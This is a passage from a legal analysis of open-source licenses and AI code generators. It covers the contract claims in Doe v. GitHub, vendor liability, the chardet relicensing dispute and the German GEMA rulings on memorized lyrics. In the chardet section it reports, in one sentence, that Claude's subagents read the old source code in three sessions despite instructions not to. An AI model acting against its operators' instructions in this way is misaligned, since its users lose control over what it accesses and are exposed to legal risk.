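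Market harm is harder to show for authors who charge nothing, but the fourth factor covers a work's "value" as well as its market. An author could point to lost users, contributors or reputation, the kinds of benefit *Jacobsen* recognized. The evidence would be stronger for a company that offers its code under the GPL and sells a separate license to customers who want to avoid copyleft, because its lost sales can be measured in money.

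Unlike novels, open-source code comes with a license that may permit training even if training is not fair use. This is because only the MIT license arguably requires notices on private copies, and a company that left the headers in its training files has met that requirement. The author has a stronger claim if the company publishes the model for others to download. If the model's parameters contain a memorized copy of the code, the company may be distributing that copy without its notice. That argument depends on a court accepting that parameters can be a copy.

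A finding that training is fair use would not make every output fair use. A date converter reproduced verbatim serves the same purpose as the original, so the reasoning in *Ross* would count against calling it transformative. *Google v. Oracle* would not settle the matter either, because Google copied the declarations that programmers use to call Java's functions but wrote for itself most of the code that carries out those functions.

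### The vendor and the developer who ships the code

If an output infringes, the author may be able to sue the vendor that supplies the generator, the developer who puts the output in a product, or both.

The developer is legally easier to sue. A developer who ships a product containing the author's code makes and distributes copies of it, and never having heard of the author is no defense. A court can reduce statutory damages to $200 per work for someone who had no reason to suspect infringement. That reduction is generally unavailable if a copyright notice appeared on published copies the developer had access to, and the author could argue that a file in a public GitHub repository was such a copy. But most authors would have little to gain from suing a small company that would have added the notice if it had known.

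The author could claim that the vendor infringed directly because its own servers produced the copy and sent it to the user. Courts, including the Ninth Circuit, require the defendant to have actually caused the copying. In a 2008 case about a cable company's remote video recorder, the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy. A vendor would compare its users to that customer, but the comparison is weak because the cable customer picked a program to record, while someone who asks for a date converter has not picked anyone's code. The vendor chose the training files and built the system that selected those 40 lines.

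The author could also try to hold the vendor responsible for the developer's infringement. The Supreme Court made that much harder in March 2026 with *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew to be repeat infringers. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, not if it merely knew that some would. A plaintiff can show that intent in two ways, by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or that it offered a service tailored to infringement.

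Code generators have many lawful uses, and vendors do not advertise them as a way to copy licensed code. After *Cox*, an author would gain little from proving that GitHub knew Copilot sometimes emits matches and lets users accept them. The author might argue that the setting allowing matches encourages infringement, but the accompanying links to the original license suggest the opposite. *Cox* does not protect a vendor from liability for copies it makes itself, so an author suing a vendor should focus on the output the vendor's servers delivered.

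Many vendors have promised to protect business customers from these suits. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products and pay any judgments or settlements, as long as they used the built-in filters and did not set out to infringe. OpenAI and Google announced similar promises that autumn. These promises don't remove the developer's liability, so an author can still sue the developer. They could make a suit more worthwhile, since a company with far more money may pay the judgment. But the vendor will also pay for the defense, so the author may face Microsoft's lawyers in a dispute over 40 lines of code.

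The filter condition also means the promise best covers the outputs least likely to cause trouble. Nobody ships the verbatim converter if the filter catches it. A customer who ships a renamed version that gets through should still be protected, depending on the current terms. Hobbyists on free plans have generally had no such promise.

### AI-assisted rewriting and the chardet dispute

A developer who wants to drop a license can now ask an AI system to rewrite the code. Chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, became a test of that approach in March 2026. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from the browser maker Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL that still requires modified versions to keep the license. Dan Blanchard had been responsible for every release since July 2012, according to the programmer Simon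 Willison. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source developers, quotes Blanchard lamenting in 2021 that there was no way to change the license.

Blanchard then used Anthropic's Claude to write version 7.0.0, kept the name and public interface, and released it under the MIT License. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to relicense the project, because modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker frames the dispute as a question of whether anyone can lawfully release an AI rewrite of copyleft software under a more permissive license.

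Companies that reimplement software have often used a "clean room" to avoid this kind of dispute. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and another team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description. The law does not require a clean room, but using one is good evidence that the second team did not copy. The chardet rewrite did not use one. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, acknowledges that the library was in Claude's training data and that Claude's subagents, helper processes working on parts of the task, read old source code in three sessions despite instructions not to. Blanchard adds that they saw only the public interface or files that Blanchard had mostly written.

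Those admissions prove access, but an infringement claim also requires that the new version contain protected expression from the original. Blanchard reports near-zero overlap on three measures and a fundamentally different architecture. One of the measures, the plagiarism detector JPlag, found an average similarity of 0.04%, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*. JPlag compares the structure of programs, so renaming variables does not disguise copying. A low average could still hide one copied function among many new ones, so the most similar passages are better evidence than the average.

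Richard Fontana, a lawyer who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new chardet to use the LGPL. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in version 7.0.0. His point is the best answer to Pilgrim on the public evidence. Pilgrim is right that modified LGPL code must keep its license, but a program that contains none of the old expression is not a modified version under copyright law. Keeping the old package name may mislead users, as ShiftMag complains, but it does not make the new code a copy.

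The same test applies if a company tells a coding agent to rewrite the date converter so the company can drop the MIT notice. If the agent returns the renamed version, the author's arrangement and comments are still there, so the company still has to keep the notice. If it returns different code, the company can probably leave the notice out, even though the agent read the original. Reading the original is still a risk, because any distinctive detail that survives will look like copying.

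The rewrite may have weakened chardet's own copyright protection. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal over copyright in AI-generated material, leaving in place lower-court rulings that require a human author. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) argues that chardet's maintainers may therefore have no copyright to license. That goes further than the rulings, since the applicant in that case had named a machine as the sole author, while Blanchard directed the work and published design documents for it. But copyright protects only the human contribution. To the extent that Claude alone determined the code's expression, copyright does not require other people to keep the MIT notice when they copy it.

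## Breach of contract: the license as an agreement

Two claims in *Doe v. GitHub* survived the appeal, both for breach of contract under California law. Authors who sue for breach of contract do not have to register their copyrights first or prove that anyone removed a notice, and they have four years to sue on a written contract, compared with three for infringement. But they must show that the company agreed to the license, though it may never have said so. They must also put a value on the missing credit and persuade a court that federal copyright law does not preempt the claim.

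### The two surviving claims

Miller mentioned "two claims for breach of contract" without describing them. In the *Second Amended Complaint*, they are Counts Two and Three.

In Count Two, the programmers accuse all the defendants of breaching the open-source licenses. They argue that the companies accepted the licenses when they used the code to build Copilot, and accept them again whenever Copilot outputs it. The alleged breaches include leaving out the author's name, the copyright notice and the license text. The programmers also complain that the companies have not offered anyone Copilot's source code. The requirement to offer source code comes from copyleft licenses and could apply only if Copilot itself counts as a work based on copyleft code.

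In Count Three, the programmers accuse GitHub alone of selling their code in breach of its own policies. Under GitHub's terms of service, users do not give it "the right to sell Your Content", and the programmers argue that charging $10 a month for Copilot amounts to selling it. They also cite GitHub's promise not to sell personal data, which its privacy statement defined to include "documents, or other files". Finally, they accuse GitHub of bad faith for attracting open-source developers and then building a product to compete with them.

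Published accounts disagree about this second claim. LWN's *Judge dismisses majority of GitHub Copilot copyright claims* (2024) quotes a report that the two surviving claims allege "an open-source license violation" and "breach of contract", which sound like the same claim. A commenter there thought Tigar had dismissed the claim against GitHub. *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*, a law firm's article in the National Law Review, mentions only the license claim as surviving.

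Judge Tigar barely discussed Count Three, the breach of contract claim. No defendant had asked him to dismiss it in the motions he decided in January and June 2024. GitHub asked him only to rule out two kinds of monetary relief. The claim therefore survives, but no judge has yet tested it.

OpenAI challenged Count Two, arguing that the attribution requirements are conditions of the permission to copy, so an author could sue only for copyright infringement if OpenAI broke them. In *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the terms were probably conditions but let the claim proceed. He relied on William Patry's copyright treatise, which says that an owner may sue for either infringement or breach of contract when a licensee breaks a condition.

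That ruling is open to question. In ordinary contract law, failing to meet a condition is a breach only if the person also promised to meet it. Someone who hears "you may copy this if you keep my name on it" has not promised anything. Most of the other authorities Tigar quoted establish that the owner may sue for infringement, but not whether a contract claim is also available. The programmers' best answer is that the licenses' terms are also worded as duties. The BSD, Apache and GPL licenses state what a distributor "must" do, and the MIT License states that the notices "shall be included".

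### Where the case stands

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (2024) set Tigar's pause to last for the length of the appeal, so the contract claims can move forward once the Ninth Circuit returns the case to him. As of 5 December 2026, no trial date or further ruling on those claims had been reported. The parties still have to exchange evidence, and Tigar has not decided whether the programmers can represent a class.

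He may also have to decide whether the case still belongs in federal court. He could hear the contract claims, which arise under state law, because they accompanied a federal claim under the DMCA. Now that the DMCA claim has failed, he may keep the contract claims or leave the programmers to refile them in a California court. The programmers could try to keep the case in federal court under the Class Action Fairness Act, which covers many class actions worth more than $5 million between citizens of different states.

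### Whether taking public code forms a contract

A breach of contract claim in California requires a contract, the plaintiff's own performance, the defendant's breach and resulting damage. Judge Tigar applied that test in a May 2023 order, which FindLaw reproduces, and found that the programmers had identified the contractual duties the companies allegedly breached. He did not decide whether the companies had agreed to those duties.

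Some free-software lawyers have denied that these licenses are contracts. Eben Moglen, for many years the Free Software Foundation's general counsel, argued that people must follow the GPL whether or not they have promised to, because copyright law forbids copying without permission. On that view, an author should sue for infringement when someone ignores the license terms.

A federal court in San Francisco took a different view in *Artifex v. Hancom*. Artifex makes Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, and offers it free under a GNU license or under a paid license with no copyleft duties. Hancom, a South Korean company, built Ghostscript into its office software without paying or releasing its source code. Artifex sued for infringement and breach of contract. Hancom argued that it had never signed anything, but in April 2017 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the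 contract claim because Hancom had used the program without buying the paid license and had told the public that it held the free one. The companies settled later that year.

The *Doe* programmers have a harder case because GitHub and OpenAI have not said publicly that they rely on the MIT License or the GPL to train their models. According to the complaint, the companies often cite fair use instead. The programmers therefore have to show that the companies accepted the licenses by their conduct.

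Under version 3 of the GPL, nobody needs to accept the license to receive or run a program, but anyone who modifies or "propagates" the code indicates acceptance by doing so. Propagating means doing something that would infringe copyright without permission, apart from running the program or changing a private copy. This definition gives AI companies a defense. If training is fair use, it needs no permission, so a company that trains on GPL code has not propagated it and has not accepted the license.

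The MIT and BSD licenses do not mention acceptance, so developers who use them must rely on general contract law to show it. Under California's Civil Code, a person can accept a proposal by taking the benefit offered with it. The Second Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004). Verio used a software robot to collect contact details from the database of Register.com, a domain registrar. Verio never clicked a button to agree, but it knew Register.com's terms and kept taking the data, so the terms bound it.

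GitHub would struggle to deny knowing that public code comes with terms. It offers the license menu, and it wrote that Copilot had seen the text of the GPL more than 700,000 times during training. It is less clear that a company accepts the terms of a particular file when its software downloads millions of files and no employee reads the header. A court could reasonably find that general knowledge of the licenses is enough, since the company chose to collect the files without checking them.

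A company that denies accepting a license also gives up the permission the license grants. That would be risky in an infringement suit, where the company would have to rely on fair use or some other permission, but it is safer in *Doe* because the programmers have not sued for infringement. In Count Two, the programmers allege that they licensed the companies to copy and distribute the code, but under the DMCA claim they alleged that the companies had no license to train on it or to distribute it through Copilot. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, but the contract claim succeeds only if the programmers did license the companies.

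National Law Review suggests that programmers who use a generator might face contract claims too. Those claims look weak when the user has never seen the license, because a person can hardly agree to terms without some notice of them, even though a person can infringe a copyright unknowingly. In the running example, the user of the date converter received 40 lines of code with no header or other offer of contract terms.

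### A television buyer who sued under the GPL

Artifex owned the code it sued over, but the plaintiff in *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* relies on its rights as a customer. The Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it contained GPL software, according to Baker Botts. It asked for the source code, considered Vizio's answers inadequate, and sued in a California state court in October 2021. The Conservancy wants the court to order Vizio to hand over the complete source code and is not seeking money.

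The Conservancy has two theories. Under the first, everyone who receives GPL software is a third-party beneficiary, someone who can enforce a contract between others because it was meant to benefit them. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the court refused to reject that theory without a trial. Under the second, Vizio offered the source code to customers, and the Conservancy accepted that offer, forming a direct contract, when its systems administrator, Paul Visscher, asked for the code.

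In December 2025 the judge, Sandy Leal, seemed ready to accept the second theory. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* describes her tentative ruling that Visscher's request had created a contract obliging Vizio to supply the code. The ruling also rejected the third-party theory, mainly on procedural grounds. In February 2026, however, Leal held that a jury would have to resolve the factual disputes. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gives 10 August 2026 as the trial date, and there were no reports of a verdict by 5 December.

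Vizio has already won one point about the extent of its duty. In the Superior Court of California, County of Orange's *Minute Order* (2025), dated 23 December, Leal granted Vizio's motion and held that the licenses do not require it to ensure that a television keeps working properly after its owner reinstalls modified software. Owners must still be able to obtain and change the source code. DLA Piper (2026) lists version 2 of the GPL among the texts the ruling interpreted. The ruling shows that a judge who treats an open-source license as a contract will read its wording closely and will not add duties just because they would serve its drafters' wider aims.

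The direct-contract theory is hard to apply to attribution. Version 2 of the GPL provides for a written offer of source code that anyone can accept, whereas the MIT License makes no separate offer to people who receive the code. A Copilot user who wants to know who wrote a function would have trouble finding a promise to tell them. The function's author is in a better position, having granted the permission and written the terms.

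### Whether training or output breaks the license

Even a company that accepted the license breaches it only by doing something the license regulates. The programmers' claim has mainly concerned Copilot's output. In May 2023 Tigar noted that they had not alleged that training itself broke the licenses, so he did not rule on that question. The current complaint lists training among the questions common to the class, but three of its four alleged breaches still concern notices missing from the output.

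That choice makes sense because training involves making private copies, and most of the licenses place no conditions on those. The programmers can point to a much clearer act of distribution when Copilot sends code to a user.

A contract claim might cover more of the same output than an infringement claim, because the MIT condition does not exclude the parts of the date converter that copyright does not protect. An author could argue that a company promised to credit those parts as well. But nobody needs permission to copy unprotected material, so the company would have received nothing in return for that promise. The argument is also weak for the GPL, which defines modification in terms of copyright permission.

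The code's author still has to show that the generator delivered it. The plaintiffs' examples came from their own prompts, so GitHub can argue at trial that the only people who received the code without its notice were its authors and their lawyers. Tigar let the claim for damages go ahead but said the amount was a separate question.

### GitHub's separate permission

GitHub has a defense that most other AI companies lack, because everyone who opens an account agrees to its terms of service. GitHub (2023) argued that those terms barred any license claim about training on public repositories. Judge Tigar called the argument irrelevant because the programmers' license claim did not concern training, so whether the terms bar such claims remains undecided.

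The GitHub terms allow the company to store, copy, analyze and display users' content as necessary to provide its service, which includes improving it. They define the service to include GitHub's products, and Copilot is one. On that reading, GitHub had permission to train Copilot on users' code, whatever license the code carried. Users also waive their rights of attribution to the extent GitHub needs to run the service, and if the waiver is unenforceable, they let GitHub use their content without attribution for the same purpose.

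The programmers have several answers. If content already comes with a license that gives GitHub the permissions it needs, the terms require no additional license. The MIT License arguably gives those permissions, so GitHub would have to rely on it and follow its conditions for code under that license. Users who joined before 2021 also agreed to terms for a site that stored and displayed code, and may not have expected "improving the service" to include selling a tool that writes it. The terms do not give GitHub permission to sell users' content or distribute it outside the service, and code that Copilot puts in a customer's product soon leaves the service.

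The defense is stronger for training than for output. Training analyzes files on GitHub's own servers, much as building a search index does, and GitHub's terms mention the index. Sending someone's function to a paying customer without the author's name is harder to describe as necessary to run the site.

The permission users grant under GitHub's terms does not cover every file, either. Suppose the author of the date converter keeps the code on a personal website and a fan uploads a copy to GitHub. The author never agreed to GitHub's terms, and the fan cannot give GitHub more permission than the MIT License gave the fan. GitHub would need to follow the MIT License for that copy.

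Count Three depends on the same terms. GitHub can say that its customers pay for a tool and that their fee is the same whether or not a suggestion matches anyone's code. The programmers would answer that the tool's value comes from the code it was trained on. GitHub's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "sell", at least for suggestions that match nothing. The programmers' privacy argument is even weaker, because people seldom think of code they publish for everyone as personal data. But it helps the programmers that by May 2023, after they had sued, GitHub had changed its definition of personal data to mention "code".

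### Whether the license binds OpenAI

OpenAI made no such agreement with the authors, so it cannot rely on GitHub's terms in the same way. Those terms give other users some rights, but let them reproduce content only on GitHub, through features such as making a linked copy of a repository. OpenAI would need to rely on the open-source licenses, fair use or its relationship with GitHub. If GitHub could share its permission with a partner that helped build Copilot, OpenAI might benefit, but that permission would not obviously cover Codex as a separate product.

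The lack of a direct agreement does not free OpenAI from the licenses, because the licenses are offers to anyone who takes the code. OpenAI's better argument is that it did not deliver Copilot's suggestions. It told Judge Tigar that the programmers were suing it over GitHub's conduct. The programmers answered that Copilot was a joint venture, which in California requires an intent to be partners, a common interest in the business, a shared understanding about profits and losses, and equal control.

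OpenAI denied having equal control, pointing out that GitHub alone had added the filter for matching suggestions. Tigar let the claim continue because the programmers had alleged that Codex powered Copilot and that the companies built and launched it together. At trial, the programmers will need proof. Evidence about who controlled Copilot and how the companies divided its revenue will matter most, because supplying an essential component does not by itself make a company a partner.

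| Issue | GitHub | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the licenses | Hosted the code and offered authors the licenses | Trained on public code that it knew often carried licenses |
| Separate permission from authors | Terms of service, with limits | None directly |
| Responsibility for output | Delivers Copilot's suggestions | Delivers Codex's; liable for Copilot's only with a closer link |
| Examples of the plaintiffs' own code | Three plaintiffs, from Copilot | None from Codex as a separate product |

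### When copyright law displaces the contract

Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that protect the same rights as copyright. Courts in the Ninth Circuit first consider whether the work is a type that copyright covers, which code is. They then compare the right the plaintiff asserts with the rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display a work. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from infringement.

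The *Doe* programmers have already lost several claims to preemption. The Northern District of California found that their claims for negligence and interference with prospective business relations were really complaints about unauthorized copying. Judge Tigar reached the same result on their claim that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves by training on the code. The programmers had described this as unauthorized "use", which can escape preemption, but he found that they were mainly objecting to the companies reproducing their code to make derivative works.

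The companies have not yet made this argument against the contract claims, but they probably still can. The programmers would answer that a promise to give credit is more than a promise not to infringe. The Copyright Act gives programmers no right to have their names on their code, so the license creates a right that the Act does not. A contract also binds only its parties, while a copyright binds everyone. The Seventh Circuit relied on that difference in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), when it enforced a software license against a man who had put a telephone directory database online.

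The contrary argument is that the duty to give credit arises only when someone copies or distributes the code. An author who complains that a company distributed a function without its notice is therefore alleging distribution on terms the owner did not allow, which is also the infringement claim. In 2009, on remand in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the model-railroad case, the trial court dismissed Jacobsen's contract claim as preempted for essentially this reason. The ruling is an awkward precedent for the programmers because it came from the same federal district as their case and involved a license that also required attribution.

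Copyleft authors have had more success. In *Versata v. Ameriprise* (2014), a federal court in Texas found that the GPL's duty to release source code was an extra element, because copyright law never requires anyone to publish code. Vizio tried to move its case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempted the Conservancy's claim. A federal judge sent it back in 2022, and the state court also rejected preemption the following year. A requirement to keep the author's name and notice is closer to what copyright controls. A contract claim over source code is therefore less likely to be preempted than one over missing credit, which is the main complaint about Copilot.

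Recent disputes over scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, have not settled the matter. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a lyrics site's claim that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Two years later, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge Alsup dismissed X's contract claim against a company that scraped public posts. He thought X was trying to create a private copyright system over material its users owned, which would undermine fair use and those users' choices.

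Unlike both companies, open-source authors own the copyright in what they want to protect. That helps with the objection that X was controlling other people's work, but not with fair use. If a court finds that training is fair use, a contract that forbids or charges for it would take back what Congress allowed everyone to do, and Alsup's reasoning would count against enforcing that contract on people who merely downloaded a public file.

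A 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity did not decide the preemption question. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the panel considered only anti-hacking laws and treated the user, rather than Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The panel expressly left open claims for breach of terms of service. Website owners are therefore likely to rely more on contracts, which should give the Ninth Circuit more chances to decide how far copyright law limits such claims.

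### What a missing credit is worth

Contract damages are meant to put the injured person where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If Copilot had delivered the date converter with its header, the author would have received no payment. A few users might have noticed the name, and one might have offered the author work. Attribution can bring such benefits, but a court will not award money for a job offer without proof that it would have come. An author who proves a breach but no measurable loss can still recover nominal damages, which may be as little as a dollar.

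Authors who also sell their code have a better way to measure their losses. Corley ruled in September 2017 that a jury could use the price of Artifex's paid license to calculate its losses from Hancom's breach. Suppose the date converter's author sells a version for $200 to companies that do not want to keep the notice. If evidence showed that ten companies would have paid had a generator not given them the code without its notice, the loss would be $2,000. Most open-source projects have no such price, and no company needs to pay to avoid a requirement as light as MIT's.

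The programmers wanted a share of GitHub's gains instead. At $100 a year, a million Copilot subscribers would bring in $100 million, far more than any author's provable loss. Tigar rejected that request in June 2024. He wrote that under California law, a party generally cannot recover the other side's unjust enrichment when a valid contract defines their rights, unless there was something like fraud, mistake or coercion. The programmers had alleged none of these in their contract claims and had not asked the court to set the contracts aside.

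The plaintiffs may be able to contest that ruling in a later appeal. In *Foster Poultry Farms v. SunTrust Bank* (2010), the Ninth Circuit said that California law can require a party that breaches a contract to give up its improper profits. Tigar found the decision but declined to follow it, noting that it was not binding and relied on a single California case in which the contract itself allowed that remedy. Open-source licenses contain no comparable term.

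The request for punitive damages failed because the programmers did not respond to GitHub's argument against it, and California law generally does not allow such damages for breach of a commercial contract. GitHub's terms also limit Count Three by excluding liability for lost profits and indirect losses that result from the use or display of users' content. The programmers cannot expect the companies to pay their lawyers either, since winners in US contract cases normally bear their own fees unless the contract says otherwise.

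A reader commenting at LWN asked why the programmers chose contract law when copyright offers statutory damages and stronger court orders. Authors who did not register their copyrights in time cannot get statutory damages, but they may still be able to use contract law to get a court order requiring credit.

Courts order a party to perform its promise only when money would be an inadequate remedy, which is likely for missing credit because it is hard to price. The programmers have asked for an injunction requiring the companies to follow every license on the code they trained on. A court would probably find that too vague to supervise, since nobody can say which of millions of licenses a given suggestion calls for. A narrower, more realistic order could require GitHub to show the source and license of every match its existing system detects, without letting users turn the feature off, and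 to insert the notice along with any code the user accepts. This order would miss heavily altered copies, but GitHub could comply with it and the court could check that it had.

### Whether authors can sue as one class

Most authors have lost too little to sue for money on their own, so a class action is their only practical option. The programmers propose two classes, one for damages and one for an injunction. Both cover anyone living in the United States who owns a US copyright and has stored work in a public GitHub repository since January 2015 under one of eleven licenses. All eleven require attribution, so the programmers can argue that every member has the same complaint.

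Standard contracts suit class actions because one ruling on what the MIT License means would apply to everyone who uses it. But the requirements in the eleven licenses take effect under different conditions, so a court might need to divide the class by license. The authors' rights in their code also differ, because some wrote all of it, others copied much of it from earlier projects, and some have employers who own it.

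The larger problem is that the class definition includes authors whose code Copilot may never have reproduced. Most of the class is probably in the same position as Does 3 and 4, who cannot seek damages because they have no example of Copilot reproducing their code. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. A federal court will also certify a damages class only if the common questions outweigh the individual ones. If each author has to show which lines Copilot delivered, to whom and how closely they matched, the individual questions will take up most of the trial.

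Alsup certified a class in *Bartz v. Anthropic* partly because Anthropic had stored the pirated books in dispute, so the parties could list the titles and match them to registered owners. A similar list might be possible here if GitHub kept Copilot's suggestions and could search them for known code. Without such records, the damages class looks unlikely to succeed.

The injunction class has better prospects, because the programmers can argue that the same tool puts all its members at risk and that one change to Copilot would protect them all. Count Three also suits a class better than Count Two does. It concerns one company and one set of terms, and if selling Copilot subscriptions counts as selling the code it trained on, GitHub broke the same promise to every member whose code it used. But that is the programmers' least persuasive reading of a contract, so Count Three may be the hardest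 claim to win.

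## Claims under the law of other countries

The Ninth Circuit interpreted an American statute, so its ruling does not bind courts abroad. Many of those courts apply a right to be named as the author of a work, which US law gives only to certain visual artists. They also hear ordinary copyright claims over copies made or delivered in their own countries. A US author can bring either claim without registering the code, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires member countries to protect each other's authors without formalities.

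### The right to be named as author

Under the Berne Convention, authors can claim authorship of their work even after selling the copyright. Lawyers call this a moral right because it protects the author's personal tie to the work rather than the income from it. When the United States joined in 1989, Congress considered existing American law sufficient and added no general right of this kind.

The moral right fits the *Doe* programmers' complaint better than section 1202(b) does, because leaving the name out is itself the violation. If Copilot gave a programmer in Berlin the verbatim date converter without its header, the author would not have to prove that anyone deleted the header or that GitHub had reason to expect infringement. Germany's Copyright Act lets authors decide whether their work carries a name and which one, and this author made that choice in the header. The renamed output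 would support the same claim if enough of the author's own expression survived, but the rewritten output would not.

Countries differ on whether the right covers software:

| Country | Right to be named as a program's author | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Authors can agree to go unnamed, sometimes simply by following trade custom |
| Japan | Yes | Users may omit the name where that fits fair practice and is unlikely to harm the author's claim to authorship |
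| Canada | Yes | Applies only where naming the author is reasonable, and authors can waive it |
| United Kingdom | No | The statute excludes computer programs |

In Germany, trade custom could be a problem for an author's claim to be named, since much commercial software does not name its programmers. An open-source author can answer that the license requires the author's name. But the moral right covers only the name, so it would not oblige GitHub to supply the rest of the MIT notice.

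A claim over missing credit in Germany may also bring in little money. In 2014 an appeals court in Cologne heard a photographer's claim against the broadcaster Deutschlandradio, which had cropped the credit off a picture offered free for noncommercial use. German courts often add 100% to the usual license fee when the credit is missing, but here the usual fee was zero, so the added amount was also zero. An author who charges nothing can therefore expect little more than an order to add the name.

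European law has a counterpart to section 1202, but it would not help claimants much. Like section 1202, it forbids "removal or alteration", so a company could repeat the argument that succeeded in the Ninth Circuit. Germany also does not apply its version to computer programs.

### The Munich rulings on memorized songs

Germany has gone further than the United States on whether a model contains copies of what it has memorized. In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against two OpenAI companies in a suit by GEMA, the society that licenses music for German songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Users could get the lyrics by giving a song's title and asking for them.

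The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorized them. It then held that memorizing a work counts as reproducing it. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, the court considered it irrelevant that the model holds the text as numerical probability values, because a copy can take any technical form. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's description of Copilot's output as new work. If the model already contains a copy of the date converter, a verbatim output looks more like another copy than a new work.

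The court also found that the chatbot's answers infringed, and it held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for them. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, while the users had typed only simple questions. An author suing in the United States would still have to argue about whether the vendor or the user made the copy.

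GEMA won an injunction, information about the use of the lyrics, and damages. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that it lost a claim that OpenAI had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. That claim concerned wrong credit, so its failure does not settle claims about a generator giving no credit. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich in September 2026, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

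On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the Regional Court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose tool generates music. Nobody disputed that Suno had trained its model on the six songs at issue, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's own prompts. GitHub had made a similar argument about the programmers' prompts to Copilot. The court largely rejected Suno's defenses. According to Conventus Law, it prohibited Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States, memorizing them in the model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and delivering the outputs.

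The judgment was not yet enforceable and the court had not set the damages when JUVE Patent published *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*. Interspace Music's *German Court Rules Against Suno in GEMA AI Copyright Case* reports that Suno disagreed with the ruling and in August was considering an appeal.

Other courts may not accept that a model's parameters contain copies. The law firm Hannes Snellman contrasts the Munich court's OpenAI ruling with *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in which the High Court in London found a week earlier that an image model did not store the photographs used to train it. Most scholars agree with the Munich court on this point, but Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* notes a minority view that memorization falls outside the reproduction right.

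### Why short pieces of code are harder

The Munich court could rule out coincidence because nobody would independently write a whole verse of "Männer". Two programmers might well write the same several lines of a date converter independently, so the author of that code would need a distinctive detail, such as a misspelled comment, to show copying.

The prompts matter too. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the Suno ruling as covering models that reproduce works in response to "relatively simple prompts". A song's title usually identifies one set of lyrics, whereas thousands of files may contain a function called `convertDate`. Doe 2's short prompt is reasonably close to a request for a song by title, but Doe 1's much longer prompt is not, and a company could argue that the user supplied much of the answer.

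Under European law, even a short copied passage can support a claim. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that an 11-word extract from a newspaper article could qualify for protection if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. But in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the court denied copyright protection to a program's functions, its programming language and its file formats. An author would therefore have to rely on much the same parts of the date converter that an American court would protect after filtering.

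Open-source authors also face a problem that GEMA did not, because their licenses already permit copying. Only the MIT license arguably requires a notice on a private copy. The licenses may therefore cover the memorized copy inside a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Most authors are better off suing over the output, or over a model that the company offers for download.

### The text and data mining exception

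Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works, including software, for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". For copies made in training, the exception affects an open-source license much as fair use would.

*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied the exception to OpenAI's copying of lyrics while assembling the training data, but not to their reproduction in the model. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of scholars, had similarly argued that the exception could cover some training operations but not every stage from assembling a dataset to generating output.

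Owners can opt out of the exception by expressly reserving the use in an appropriate way, which for online material can mean a machine-readable notice. An ordinary open-source notice probably does not qualify. The MIT License lets people copy the code "without restriction", provided they keep the notice, and does not mention data mining. The GPL restricts how code is shared, but it also acknowledges rights of "fair use or other equivalent", which could include this exception.

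An author could reserve the right to mine the code in a separate line of the header. That would not ban training, because the open-source license would still permit copying. But a company could no longer rely on the exception, so it would have to follow the license. The line would matter mainly for MIT code, where the company might have to keep the notice in its training files.

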